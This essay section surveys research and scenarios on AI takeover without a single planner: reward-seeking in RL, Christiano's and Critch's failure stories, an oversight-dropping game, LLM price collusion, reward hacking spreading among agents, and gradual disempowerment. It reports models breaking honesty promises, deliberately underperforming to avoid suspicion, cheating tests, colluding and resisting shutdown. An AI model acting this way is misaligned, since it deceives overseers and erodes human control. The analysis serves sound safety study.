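The most relevant experiments concern reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes behaviour that scored well more likely. The grader is often a program, such as one that runs tests on the model's code. A reward-seeking model works out what the grader will reward and does that, even if the developer wanted something else.

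*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to suggest how reward-seeking could gain an advantage during training. A model trained on only one kind of task can do well with habits that suit that task, without reasoning about rewards. When training covers thousands of kinds of task, each narrow habit helps with only a few of them, but working out what the grader rewards helps with nearly all. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out extremely rare and still take over if the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs, and the boundary between taking over and failing to do so is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

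Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) puts this kind of reasoning in measurable terms. Teun van der Weij wrote it with colleagues at Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception, and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL, and they checked it against several kinds of RL training. It predicts that making training more varied without using more computing power will favour strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. This supports the general form of Christiano's argument, because it shows how a trait can spread without anyone choosing it. But the same pressures would favour any widely useful trait, presumably including careful checking of one's own work.

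Reward-seeking is hard to detect in a real model because a reward-seeker and an intent-aligned model do the same thing whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues got around this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) by changing what models believed. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, about a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never described how AI models behave, so neither copy had an example to imitate. The researchers gave both copies coding tasks and compared how often each style appeared. The more the code followed the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking they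 judged the model to be.

The researchers had to set the two parties against each other because models make inferences about one party from what they learn about another. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law required a certain style. It inferred that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. To check the improved method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified each model's real target.

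Højmark and colleagues then tested snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents left out the grader and described conflicts between users, leadership and European law, the models' preferences changed comparatively little over the run.

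The researchers also ran a more consequential test than the one on coding style. A model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but had to break the promise to complete its task. When the documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, a late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time. When the preferences were reversed, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late snapshot's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so the main effect was that it became much more honest once it believed the grader wanted honesty.

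In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, training the model to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also found examples of models behaving well in order to do well on a test. One model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted the code that users would prefer. Anthropic had reported another case, in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. These examples fit Christiano's warning about rewarding systems that seem nice, but the researchers hand-picked the first two transcripts, and the examples don't show how common the behaviour is.

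The o3 result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a blog post by vigji (2026), describes a course project that tried to replicate the result and did not find the effect. The project used Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. Perhaps Olmo's training was too small or too uniform to favour reward-seeking, which would be consistent with the theory. But that explanation needs to be tested before both the positive result and the failed replication can count as support for the theory.

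Developers may also be able to change what training selects for. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motivations, including reward-seeking, that would do about as well as possible in training, but considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. One reason is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that a particular kind of cheating is acceptable. The model can then cheat in that way without learning to act against instructions, so a model with good motives no longer scores worse than one that would cheat without permission. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy that can still have undesirable side effects.

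Even a thoroughly reward-seeking model might not be influence-seeking in Christiano's sense. It might seek only a high score on the current task, and so have no reason to wait years for a chance to take power. Or it might seek a high score so that developers leave its goals alone and give it more to do. Højmark and colleagues' method cannot distinguish these two kinds of model, since both follow the grader.

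The second kind would have to reason about what happens after the current task, and there are early signs that models can. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) noticed a Chinese model reasoning, unprompted, that a bad action might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers shared. A model with worse goals could use the same reasoning to protect them.

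### Why people might not recover

The breakdown in Part II depends on what happens after people deploy such systems widely. Early on, an influence-seeker gains most by being useful, such as by earning money for its owners or giving sensible policy advice, because people would replace it if it misbehaved. Some systems misjudge this and fail in public. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or a police system might start seizing resources when officials try to shut it down. People deal with these failures one at a time, and if they do it well, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would persuade them to mount a larger response.

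Meanwhile people depend on AI for more and more of what keeps society running, until they could not recover if many systems failed at once. Christiano argues that this changes the systems' incentives. The systems had behaved well because people could punish them and because they could gain more influence by cooperating. Now a system may do better by securing a position in whatever comes after a collapse. The systems don't need to agree on when to act, because a war, natural disaster or cyberattack can set them off. The first few failures, along with mistakes by frightened people, make the disturbance worse and push other systems into situations unlike any they met in training.

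Engineers can restart the power stations after an ordinary blackout, but after this kind of failure many of the systems they need for repairs have failed too, and the influence-seeking systems remain, too capable for people to remove. Christiano also describes a version without visible destruction, in which military leaders give an order and nothing happens. They try to respond, but their response depends on the same machinery.

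The o3 promise test shows this change in incentives on a small scale, since the same snapshot was mostly honest or mostly dishonest depending on what it believed would be rewarded. Extending that result to a whole society takes several more steps, because the experiment tested one company's model on a narrow set of tasks, with beliefs that researchers had implanted. Christiano argues that his concern applies equally when the trial and error consists of engineers adjusting an automated company. In an economy, however, customers, courts and rival firms also do some of the selecting, and neither Højmark and colleagues nor van der Weij and colleagues studied what those groups select for. Their results also don't show that different companies' systems would fail together. That would be more likely if most AI systems were copies of a few models and shared a flaw, but if they came from many developers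 and had different flaws, some would probably keep working.

### Force

Carl Shulman, another researcher who has written about AI risk, objected in a comment on the 2019 post that its wording misled readers into thinking that Christiano's scenarios did not involve robot armies seizing control of the world. Shulman argued that every effective army would be robotic by then. In a conflict with AI systems, even a united humanity would face military force it could not overcome. As an example of the misreading, he cited a Vox article apparently based on a much less violent interpretation of the post. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of Part II, though he did not think they were a short-term concern in Part I.

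*What failure looks like* contains hints of force, such as the police system that resists being shut down and the military order that nobody carries out. But when Christiano writes that people lose their influence, or can't get rid of the remaining systems, he mostly leaves out what would happen to someone who tried. People who haven't noticed a harm, or can't agree on what to do about it, may leave a system running without anyone forcing them to. Once they have noticed and agreed to shut it down, something has to stop them, and in Part II that would be the AI systems that control the weapons.

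Part II is still agentless in the sense that no single system's plan explains the catastrophe. If one influence-seeker had been honest, the others would have brought about much the same result. The label fits the buildup of danger better than the ending, in which AI systems deliberately act against people. Part I fits the label better, at least until people seriously try to take back control.

Shulman's objection also draws attention to decisions that are easy to miss in Christiano's version. Ministers, generals and legislators have to approve the budgets for automating police forces and armies, and decide which weapons an AI system may control. There are few such people in any one country, and they have a better chance of changing the outcome than a manager choosing accounting software. Whether they would feel able to refuse depends largely on what they believe rival states are doing.

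## Competition that continues whoever takes part

A general who dislikes autonomous weapons may still buy them because a rival state has them, and the general's successor would probably do the same. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes catastrophes caused by such pressures. His first example of a RAAP is a harmless one, a group of people walking to a restaurant.

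A group's walk to a restaurant is robust in the sense that if one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and that person soon hurries to catch up. The walk is also agent-agnostic, which means that someone has to fill each role but it doesn't much matter who. Those at the front choose the route and those at the back mostly follow, but different people can lead at different times and the group still reaches the restaurant.

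Critch thinks a robust process probably has a control loop, a mechanism that corrects the process when it strays from its course, as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. Among the walkers, the loop is each straggler's wish not to be left behind. In a market, a firm that produces too slowly loses customers, so it speeds up or shrinks. The market's loop is stronger in one respect, because it can replace participants as well as change their behaviour.

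Critch suspects that aligning or shutting down one company's AI system may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe, and may even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies operate. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person not to go, because a person who leaves alone gives up the company of friends.

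### The production web

In version 1a of the production web, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Software companies use it to build management assistants, which study a firm's cash flow, messages and working relationships and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the assistants can also direct staff and settle disputes. Firms that don't use the assistants fall behind, so they spread through nearly every industry and replace managers at many levels, sometimes including chief executives.

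The most automated firms negotiate faster and more inventively than the others and begin to trade mainly among themselves. They include mining, property, construction and utility companies, along with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can run without input from outside firms. One of them develops an assistant that does engineering, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers have left with very generous retirement packages.

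Each firm's objective is roughly to maximise production in its industry, but its exact objective is whatever training left in a large, opaque network of parameters during the early boom in management software. Goods are plentiful and very cheap. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail to audit. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Courts can do little because competition law depends on whether consumers are worse off, and at these prices they don't appear to be.

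By the time people agree that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and supply people's basic needs, so nobody can stop the firms. They no longer have to please anyone, and less and less of what they do benefits humans. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

Critch then retells the story with variations. In version 1b, the first product is a coding assistant, so engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In version 1c, banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports on how each firm's spending will benefit society. Some countries relax these rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. The stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. When citizens ask their governments to shut the web down, the governments find that doing so would require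 a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Version 1d is much faster. The fictional company CoinMart gives away software that can negotiate, to get people to use its new currency. Developers use the software to create decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), here programs that make deals and hold money without a human manager. There are five by day 30, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. Some run anonymous news sites that publish true information selected to make companies more willing to deal with DAOs. By the end of the first year, DAOs are building 100,000 free houses a day, and most people are delighted. Early in the second year they broker nuclear disarmament, partly by sending armed drones to visit heads of state. Three DAOs then divide the planet into sectors to avoid fighting one another, and cover it with factories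 that build more factories.

All four versions move from less automation to more, and from human control to human extinction. The ending is the same whether management or engineering is automated first, and whether firms bypass the banks or the banks automate.

This illustrates what robustness would look like, but it can't show that a real economy would behave this way, because Critch chose each ending, just as *AI 2027* chose how its committee voted. Looking for changes that break the story would be more informative. An obvious candidate is in version 1c, where regulators notice the problem early and try to act, but fail because other countries undercut them. That part of the story would not work if the largest economies kept the same rules. Version 1d depends on more than competition, since its organisations manipulate the news and threaten heads of state. They are deliberately acting against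 people, much like the AI systems that control the weapons in Christiano's second story.

### Taking people out of the loop, or leaving them in

The flash war, in which a false alarm leads to mutual annihilation, applies the same method to a single decision. In one version, each country's detection system retaliates automatically. In the other, people monitor the system under public orders to retaliate if it detects an attack. When a malfunction falsely reports an attack to one team, the team follows its orders. Adding people doesn't change the ending, because a threat to retaliate deters an attack only if the other side believes that the staff will obey.

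Real staff don't always obey. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Deterrence had made the situation dangerous whoever was on duty, but the outcome may have depended on Petrov, because a different officer might have passed the warning on.

Critch also accepts that more reliable detection would make a flash war less likely, and that a slower war would give people more time to make peace. But he doesn't think a slower war would necessarily be safe, because each side might reluctantly keep building robots to kill the other's citizens until nobody was left.

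### Earlier and later versions of the idea

Scott Alexander, who later worked on *AI 2027*, asked in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) who keeps a system going if everyone in it hates it. His answer was "Moloch", a god associated with child sacrifice, whose name he uses for incentives that make people give up things they value in order to compete.

Alexander applied the idea to companies in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He imagines a firm that makes batteries for electric cars, whose inventor may be a scientist who really believes in technology. The firm replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with a superintelligent business program. Each replacement makes sense for profits but removes someone who wanted something other than profit. If enough firms did this, economic activity could gradually lose all connection to human purposes.

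Critch added the claim that the participants can swap roles, and drew more attention to the control loops that keep such a process going. In 2023 he and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published *TASRA*, which classifies large-scale risks from AI by who is accountable. Its first category, diffusion of responsibility, covers harm from technology that many people build and use but for which no one person is mainly accountable. The production web is one example in this category.

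### A game with two firms

A simple game shows how competition can defeat good intentions. Suppose two firms use AI to run most of their business, and each must decide whether to keep human oversight, in which people check the AI's important decisions before it acts. If both firms keep it, each earns 10. If only one drops it, that firm moves faster without the checks, wins customers and earns 13, while its rival earns 4. If both drop it, neither has an advantage, both lose money to unchecked mistakes, and each earns 6.

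| A firm's choice | If its rival keeps oversight | If its rival drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep oversight | 10 | 4 |
| Drop oversight | 13 | 6 |
| Drop oversight, at a cost of 4 | 9 | 2 |

Without the extra cost, dropping oversight is the dominant strategy, meaning it earns a firm more whatever its rival does. If the rival keeps oversight, the firm gets 13 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If the rival drops oversight, the firm gets 6 by dropping it too and 4 by keeping it. So both firms drop oversight and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

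Good values at one firm can delay the loss of oversight without preventing it. Suppose that one firm's managers object to unsupervised AI and count dropping oversight as a loss of 4. If their rival keeps oversight, dropping it is worth 9 to them and keeping it is worth 10. If their rival drops it, the values are 2 and 4. They keep oversight in either case. Their rival has no such objection and drops it, so the scrupulous firm earns 4 a year while its rival earns 13. After ten years the rival has made 90 more, which it can spend on lower prices, better AI or buying the other firm. The scrupulous firm's shareholders might also replace the managers.

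A charge of 4 on every firm that drops oversight changes the result, because both firms now make the comparison that only the scrupulous managers made before. Keeping oversight is therefore dominant for both, so each earns 10 and neither pays the charge. The charge works because it applies to every firm. A scruple would work equally well if both firms and any firm that might enter the market had it.

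The charge also has to be large enough. A firm gains 3 by dropping oversight if its rival keeps it and 2 if its rival drops it, so keeping oversight is the dominant choice only if the charge is above 3. With a charge of 2.5, each firm would do best by making the opposite choice to its rival's, and the likely result is one firm with oversight and one without. With a charge below 2, both firms would still drop oversight.

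The argument depends on several assumptions, the first of which is that a firm profits from dropping oversight. If customers or insurers avoided unsupervised firms, the 13 might fall to 9 and the dilemma would disappear. Critch notes that some industries have competed to improve their standards.

In the game, the firms also can't respond to each other over time. Suppose instead that they choose again every quarter, and each keeps oversight until the other drops it, then drops it permanently. A firm that drops oversight first gains 3 once and loses 4 in every later quarter. This isn't worthwhile if the firm values next quarter's profit at more than three sevenths, or about 43%, as much as the same profit today. Most firms are more patient than that. But the arrangement works only if each firm can find out what its rival did and survive long enough to respond. If one quarter of earning 4 against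 its rival's 13 would ruin the slower firm, its threat to respond won't deter the rival. More firms would make the arrangement harder to maintain.

Finally, the game doesn't end in catastrophe. Two firms earning 6 are worse off than they could be, but they could still restore oversight if they reached an agreement or a government imposed a charge. For the game to lead to the production web, people would also have to lose the ability to reverse course. Christiano and Shulman questioned whether AI systems aligned with their owners would let that happen.

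### High prices without an agreement

Researchers can use pricing to test how software plays this kind of game. Two firms do well if both charge high prices, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the other, and if both cut prices they both earn less. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had pairs of simple learning programs play this pricing game repeatedly. Each program used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated profit from each action in each situation and updates it during play. The programs had 15 prices to choose from and could base each choice only on the two prices from the previous period. At first they tried prices at random, then increasingly chose whichever had worked best.

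Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices. Their profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the level expected under ordinary competition to that of a monopoly. To test whether the programs had simply failed to learn how to compete, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for one period. The other cut its price in response, and the two usually took five to seven periods to return to their old prices. More than 95% of the time, the first program lost money by cutting its price.

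The programs had learned something like the strategy that preserves oversight in the repeated game above, though with a milder, temporary punishment. This strategy depended on the same conditions, and prices fell close to the competitive level when the programs had no memory or gave little weight to future profit. Adding firms also helped customers somewhat, as the profit figure fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four.

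These programs learned too slowly for most real markets. With mid-range settings they needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, which is more than a year and a half for a shop that changes its prices every minute. Large language models don't have this problem because they have already learned a great deal from text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of GPT-4 agents to each maximise a firm's long-run profit, and ran each pair for 300 periods. In each period an agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales, wrote down its plans, and set a price.

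The researchers used two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that profit was the main goal, and the other said that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Neither mentioned collusion. Both led to prices above the competitive level, and the first brought the firms close to monopoly profits. Fish and colleagues also restarted runs partway and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, which suggests that plans to avoid price wars were part of the cause of the high prices.

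The effect persisted when the researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, in February 2026. With the first set of instructions, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. They point out that a cautious merchant might ask a chatbot whether it would collude, be told that it would not, and end up charging collusive prices anyway. Prices could therefore be collusive even if every merchant in the market acted in good faith.

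Evidence also comes from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. In local markets with only two stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. Competition law generally treats high prices as collusion only if there was an agreement, so it is unclear who would be liable if no person intended the result.

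The petrol study covers real firms, but their software sets only the price. People still own the stations, decide what the software should aim for, and can turn it off. The laboratory markets are even simpler, with a few sellers, fixed costs and no bankruptcies.

These results support one part of Critch's argument, since separate systems produced an outcome that nobody had planned. They fit less well with the idea that automated firms will compete ever harder, because here the programs learned to compete less. Software that can avoid a price war without an agreement might also avoid a race to drop human oversight, although firms can observe each other's prices more easily than their oversight. A petrol station can find out within minutes that its neighbour has cut prices, while a firm might not learn for months that a rival had stopped checking its AI's decisions.

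### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

AI agents can also go wrong together by copying one another. Sumer Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a separate session of an AI model. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. They were told not to write code just to pass a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

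Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, labeled to show whether the automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced most of the difference from agents working alone to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

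Catching a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. The record still contained code that worked.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were honest, and no labels showed which code had passed. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of other agents. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds.

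The cheating in this study falls short of a RAAP. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule, so whatever had been spreading the cheat did not sustain itself. The cheating also depended on which model took part. About four fifths of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. That may not be true of Anthropic's models in general, since another research group found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

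Other evidence suggests the effect isn't limited to one laboratory set-up. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes fraudulent mathematical proofs spreading through a library that automatically stored every accepted proof. It is harder to say how much copying contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents were unlikely to find their shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have needed little encouragement.

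Vaid's experiments differ from an economy in that he planted the first cheat in most of them, every task was a coding problem with one bad test, and the agents did not compete for customers or money. Competition could make cheating more common. Even without it, seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test raised cheating from 0% to 14%. Claude Opus 5.5 lost nothing by reporting the fault, but a firm that relied on it would lose business if customers paid only for code that passed the tests and its rivals' models cheated.

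## What happens when institutions stop needing people

The companies in Critch's production web become dangerous once they can do without human workers and customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., ICML 2025) extends this idea to governments and culture. In its scenario, AI improves in small steps, and no AI system has to plan a takeover. People and institutions hand over work to AI because they benefit from doing so, and humanity permanently loses the ability to influence its own future.

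The argument makes six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on course partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
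4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A rich industry can pay for favourable laws, for example, and then grow richer.
6. If all the systems drift away from what people want, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

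### Voting, buying and being needed

People have explicit control over an institution when they act to change it, such as by voting, striking or boycotting. The implicit alignment of society is the tendency of economies, states and cultures to serve people because they depend on people's work and cooperation. A worker in a rich city can buy a coffee, although few of the farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it care whether that person gets one. They supply it for the money, which the customer has because someone pays for his or her work.

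People's formal means of controlling institutions often work only because those institutions need their labor, money or cooperation. A strike puts pressure on an employer only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the boycotters have money to spend. An election result takes effect because officials and soldiers accept it. If AI makes institutions less dependent on people, it could therefore weaken people's rights without any change to the constitution.

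Being needed has never guaranteed people decent treatment. Slave plantations, for example, depended completely on human labour. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide while depending on people. They claim only that people kept some influence over the system in all those cases, and that a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. An automated system might be able to keep running without meeting those needs.

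### The economy

Workers have received about 60% of US GDP as income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% when GDP is measured by spending. People therefore do much of the producing and most of the buying. Kulveit and colleagues expect both to change if AI replaces human labour, since most people can only spend what they earn.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, and people moved to other work. A calculator could do the sums, but somebody still had to decide which sums to do. AI may learn to do that too, along with nearly every other kind of thinking, which would leave displaced workers with no other work to move to. The economic part of the argument depends on this prediction, because people would probably keep much of their bargaining power if they remained essential to some large part of the economy,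 however capable AI became elsewhere.

Competition gives firms a reason to automate, as it does in Critch's story, but Kulveit and colleagues add less obvious ones. Employing a person means complying with rules on wages, safety and payroll taxes, few of which apply to software. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. Suppose a hospital expects AI to read its scans within ten years, so it trains fewer radiologists. When it later runs short, it has to rely on AI even if the AI is worse than promised.

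Rising wages would not be a reliable sign that people were safe. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate a simplified model, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages grow during the early years of automation, then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but stay well off, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet basic needs. In an invented example of relative disempowerment, an economy produces 100 a year and pays workers 60 of it. AI then raises output to 1,000, but the workers' share falls to 9%. They now earn 90 and can buy 50% more than before, so the change would look like a boom. But their spending, which used to guide most of what the economy produced, now guides less than a tenth of it.

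Suppose the workers' food, housing and energy used to cost 40, but companies that need land and electricity for data centres bid the price up to 120. Workers who earn 90 can no longer afford these necessities, even if films, games and virtual companions are almost free. This is absolute disempowerment, even though nominal wages haven't fallen.

Who controls the other 910 also matters. If human shareholders do, power has moved from many people to a few, which is bad for most people but leaves some humans in charge. Kulveit and colleagues are more worried that AI systems would make the decisions, because shareholders could not keep up with the speed and scale of the investments. They cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital doesn't secure power during rapid growth. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution far richer than everyone else and still lost power to entrepreneurs.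 But those entrepreneurs were human and shared basic needs, such as food, that AI systems don't have.

### States

Governments have long needed their citizens' taxes, labour and military service. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need did much to make states more responsive to their people. A ruler who wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues give the later examples of South Korea and Taiwan, which became democracies about two generations after their autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law.

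Rentier states suggest what may happen when a government needs its citizens less. These states get much of their income from a source such as oil instead of from taxes on their citizens. People who pay little tax tend to participate less in politics, and the government can spend the oil money on keeping the elite and the army loyal. Taxes on a few highly automated companies could play the same role as oil.

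Norway is an obvious counterexample. It was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can apparently survive a change in where the state's money comes from. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, ministries and armed forces. Oil can replace taxpayers, but AI might also replace police officers, judges and soldiers, and every oil state has still needed at least some of these people. The comparison therefore shows which way incentives would push a fully automated state, but not how that state would behave.

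Security forces may be the most important case. A government that badly mistreats the families of its soldiers risks a coup, or an army that stands aside while others overthrow it. Individual soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces have no relatives in the crowd, and a government with good enough surveillance might stop a protest before it starts. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials would also appeal to rulers, because a system that stays under control doesn't take bribes or build its own following.

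People could also lose influence over the legal system, in a way that is harder to notice. Politicians would still pass laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them, and what existing law requires. The law could become so complicated that citizens would need an AI to understand it, much as they now need a lawyer for a difficult contract. Meanwhile, crime and petty corruption might fall and public services might improve, so voters could reasonably approve of every step.

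In the worst version, the state ends up serving its own survival and treating people as a nuisance. The paper is less clear about why a state that no longer needs people would act against them. If a president and a few generals still gave the orders, the result would be a dictatorship with unusually good tools, and a historian could explain it by their decisions. The story would be agentless only if the people at the top also depended on advice they could no longer judge.

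### Culture

The third system is culture, which Kulveit and colleagues take to include beliefs, customs and values as well as art and media. They treat it as something that evolves. Recipes, songs, religions and political ideas compete to spread, and until now all of them have needed people to carry them. A better way to store grain spread partly because the people who used it survived. Harmful ideas could also spread by appealing to fear or vanity, but those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them.

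AI systems can now write and recommend cultural works, and they also learn from them, because what people post online becomes training data for later models. An idea might therefore spread because machines reproduce it easily, even if it doesn't benefit people. The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the data used to train other companies' models. A few lines of prompting could later make Meta's Llama 3.1 model behave like Sydney.

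Sydney did little harm, and people did most of the spreading because they found it fascinating. So it is a better example of machines preserving an idea than of an idea that no longer needs people. A faster pace of change may be a more immediate problem. People took years to learn to distrust spam and to worry about what social media was doing to them. AI can produce and test new kinds of persuasion much faster than that.

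Kulveit and colleagues cite Indigenous peoples in North America as an example of relative disempowerment in culture. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and share it more widely, but their cultures have little influence over the countries they live in. Human culture as a whole could similarly flourish while becoming marginal.

The claim about culture is the hardest part of the argument to test, because culture shapes what people want. If many people in 2040 prefer AI partners to human ones, some observers will call it disempowerment and others a change in taste. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, noting that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. So a cultural change that would horrify people today doesn't by itself show that people have lost influence. The evidence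 would be stronger if the people of 2040 disliked the change and found that they couldn't reverse it.

### Why one system may not rescue another

Governments regulate companies, voters replace governments, and public opinion restrains both. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let these systems check each other can also spread harm between them. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence governments and make smoking attractive. If AI made an industry much richer and less dependent on people, the industry could spend more on lobbying for rules that let it automate further.

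Even a successful rescue can create a new weakness. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies and pays every household enough to replace its lost wages. Incomes recover, but the economy now serves people only because the state makes it do so, and the state no longer needs those people's taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Some invented figures for one household make the change easier to see:

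| Per year | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $60,000 | $0 |
| Tax the household pays | $15,000 | $0 |
| Payments from the state | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Money the household can spend | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| What the state loses if the household stops working | $15,000 | $0 |
| What the household loses if the state stops paying | $5,000 | $50,000 |

The household is exactly as well off as before. But in a dispute, it could once make the state lose more than the state could easily take from it. Now it could lose everything and has no way to impose a loss on the state in return.

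Ngo's *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026) helps explain why this matters even if the state never stops paying. Richard Ngo, who writes about AI safety, roughly defines autonomy as the ability of individuals, families, communities or nations to survive and pursue their plans even when others are hostile. He argues that economists usually think about small changes to present conditions, while political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. If a tyrant occasionally executes people who seem disloyal, other subjects may start punishing dissidents themselves to prove their loyalty, so a few executions can be enough to control everyone. A government that could cut off a household's entire income might likewise get obedience without ever doing so.

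Ngo's discussion of free trade shows how a country can lose autonomy through ordinary, sensible purchases. The United States gained economically from moving manufacturing abroad, but most of its military supply chains now depend on Chinese production. Some people think trade makes war less likely because China depends on the United States too. Ngo replies that the dependence is lopsided, because America relies on China for the industrial goods it would need in a war. He also thinks the decline of manufacturing shifted power within the United States towards the coasts, since factories were spread across more states than finance and software are.

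Readers of Ngo's essay objected that economics already has tools for studying threats and commitments, such as repeated game theory. One argued that a country could keep its factories more cheaply by subsidising them than by restricting trade. These are fair criticisms of Ngo's account of economics, but the problem remains. A government has to notice that it is losing something valuable before it will pay to keep it, and efficiency savings are much easier to measure than lost autonomy. In that respect, the essay describes a version of Christiano's first story in which people do the optimising.

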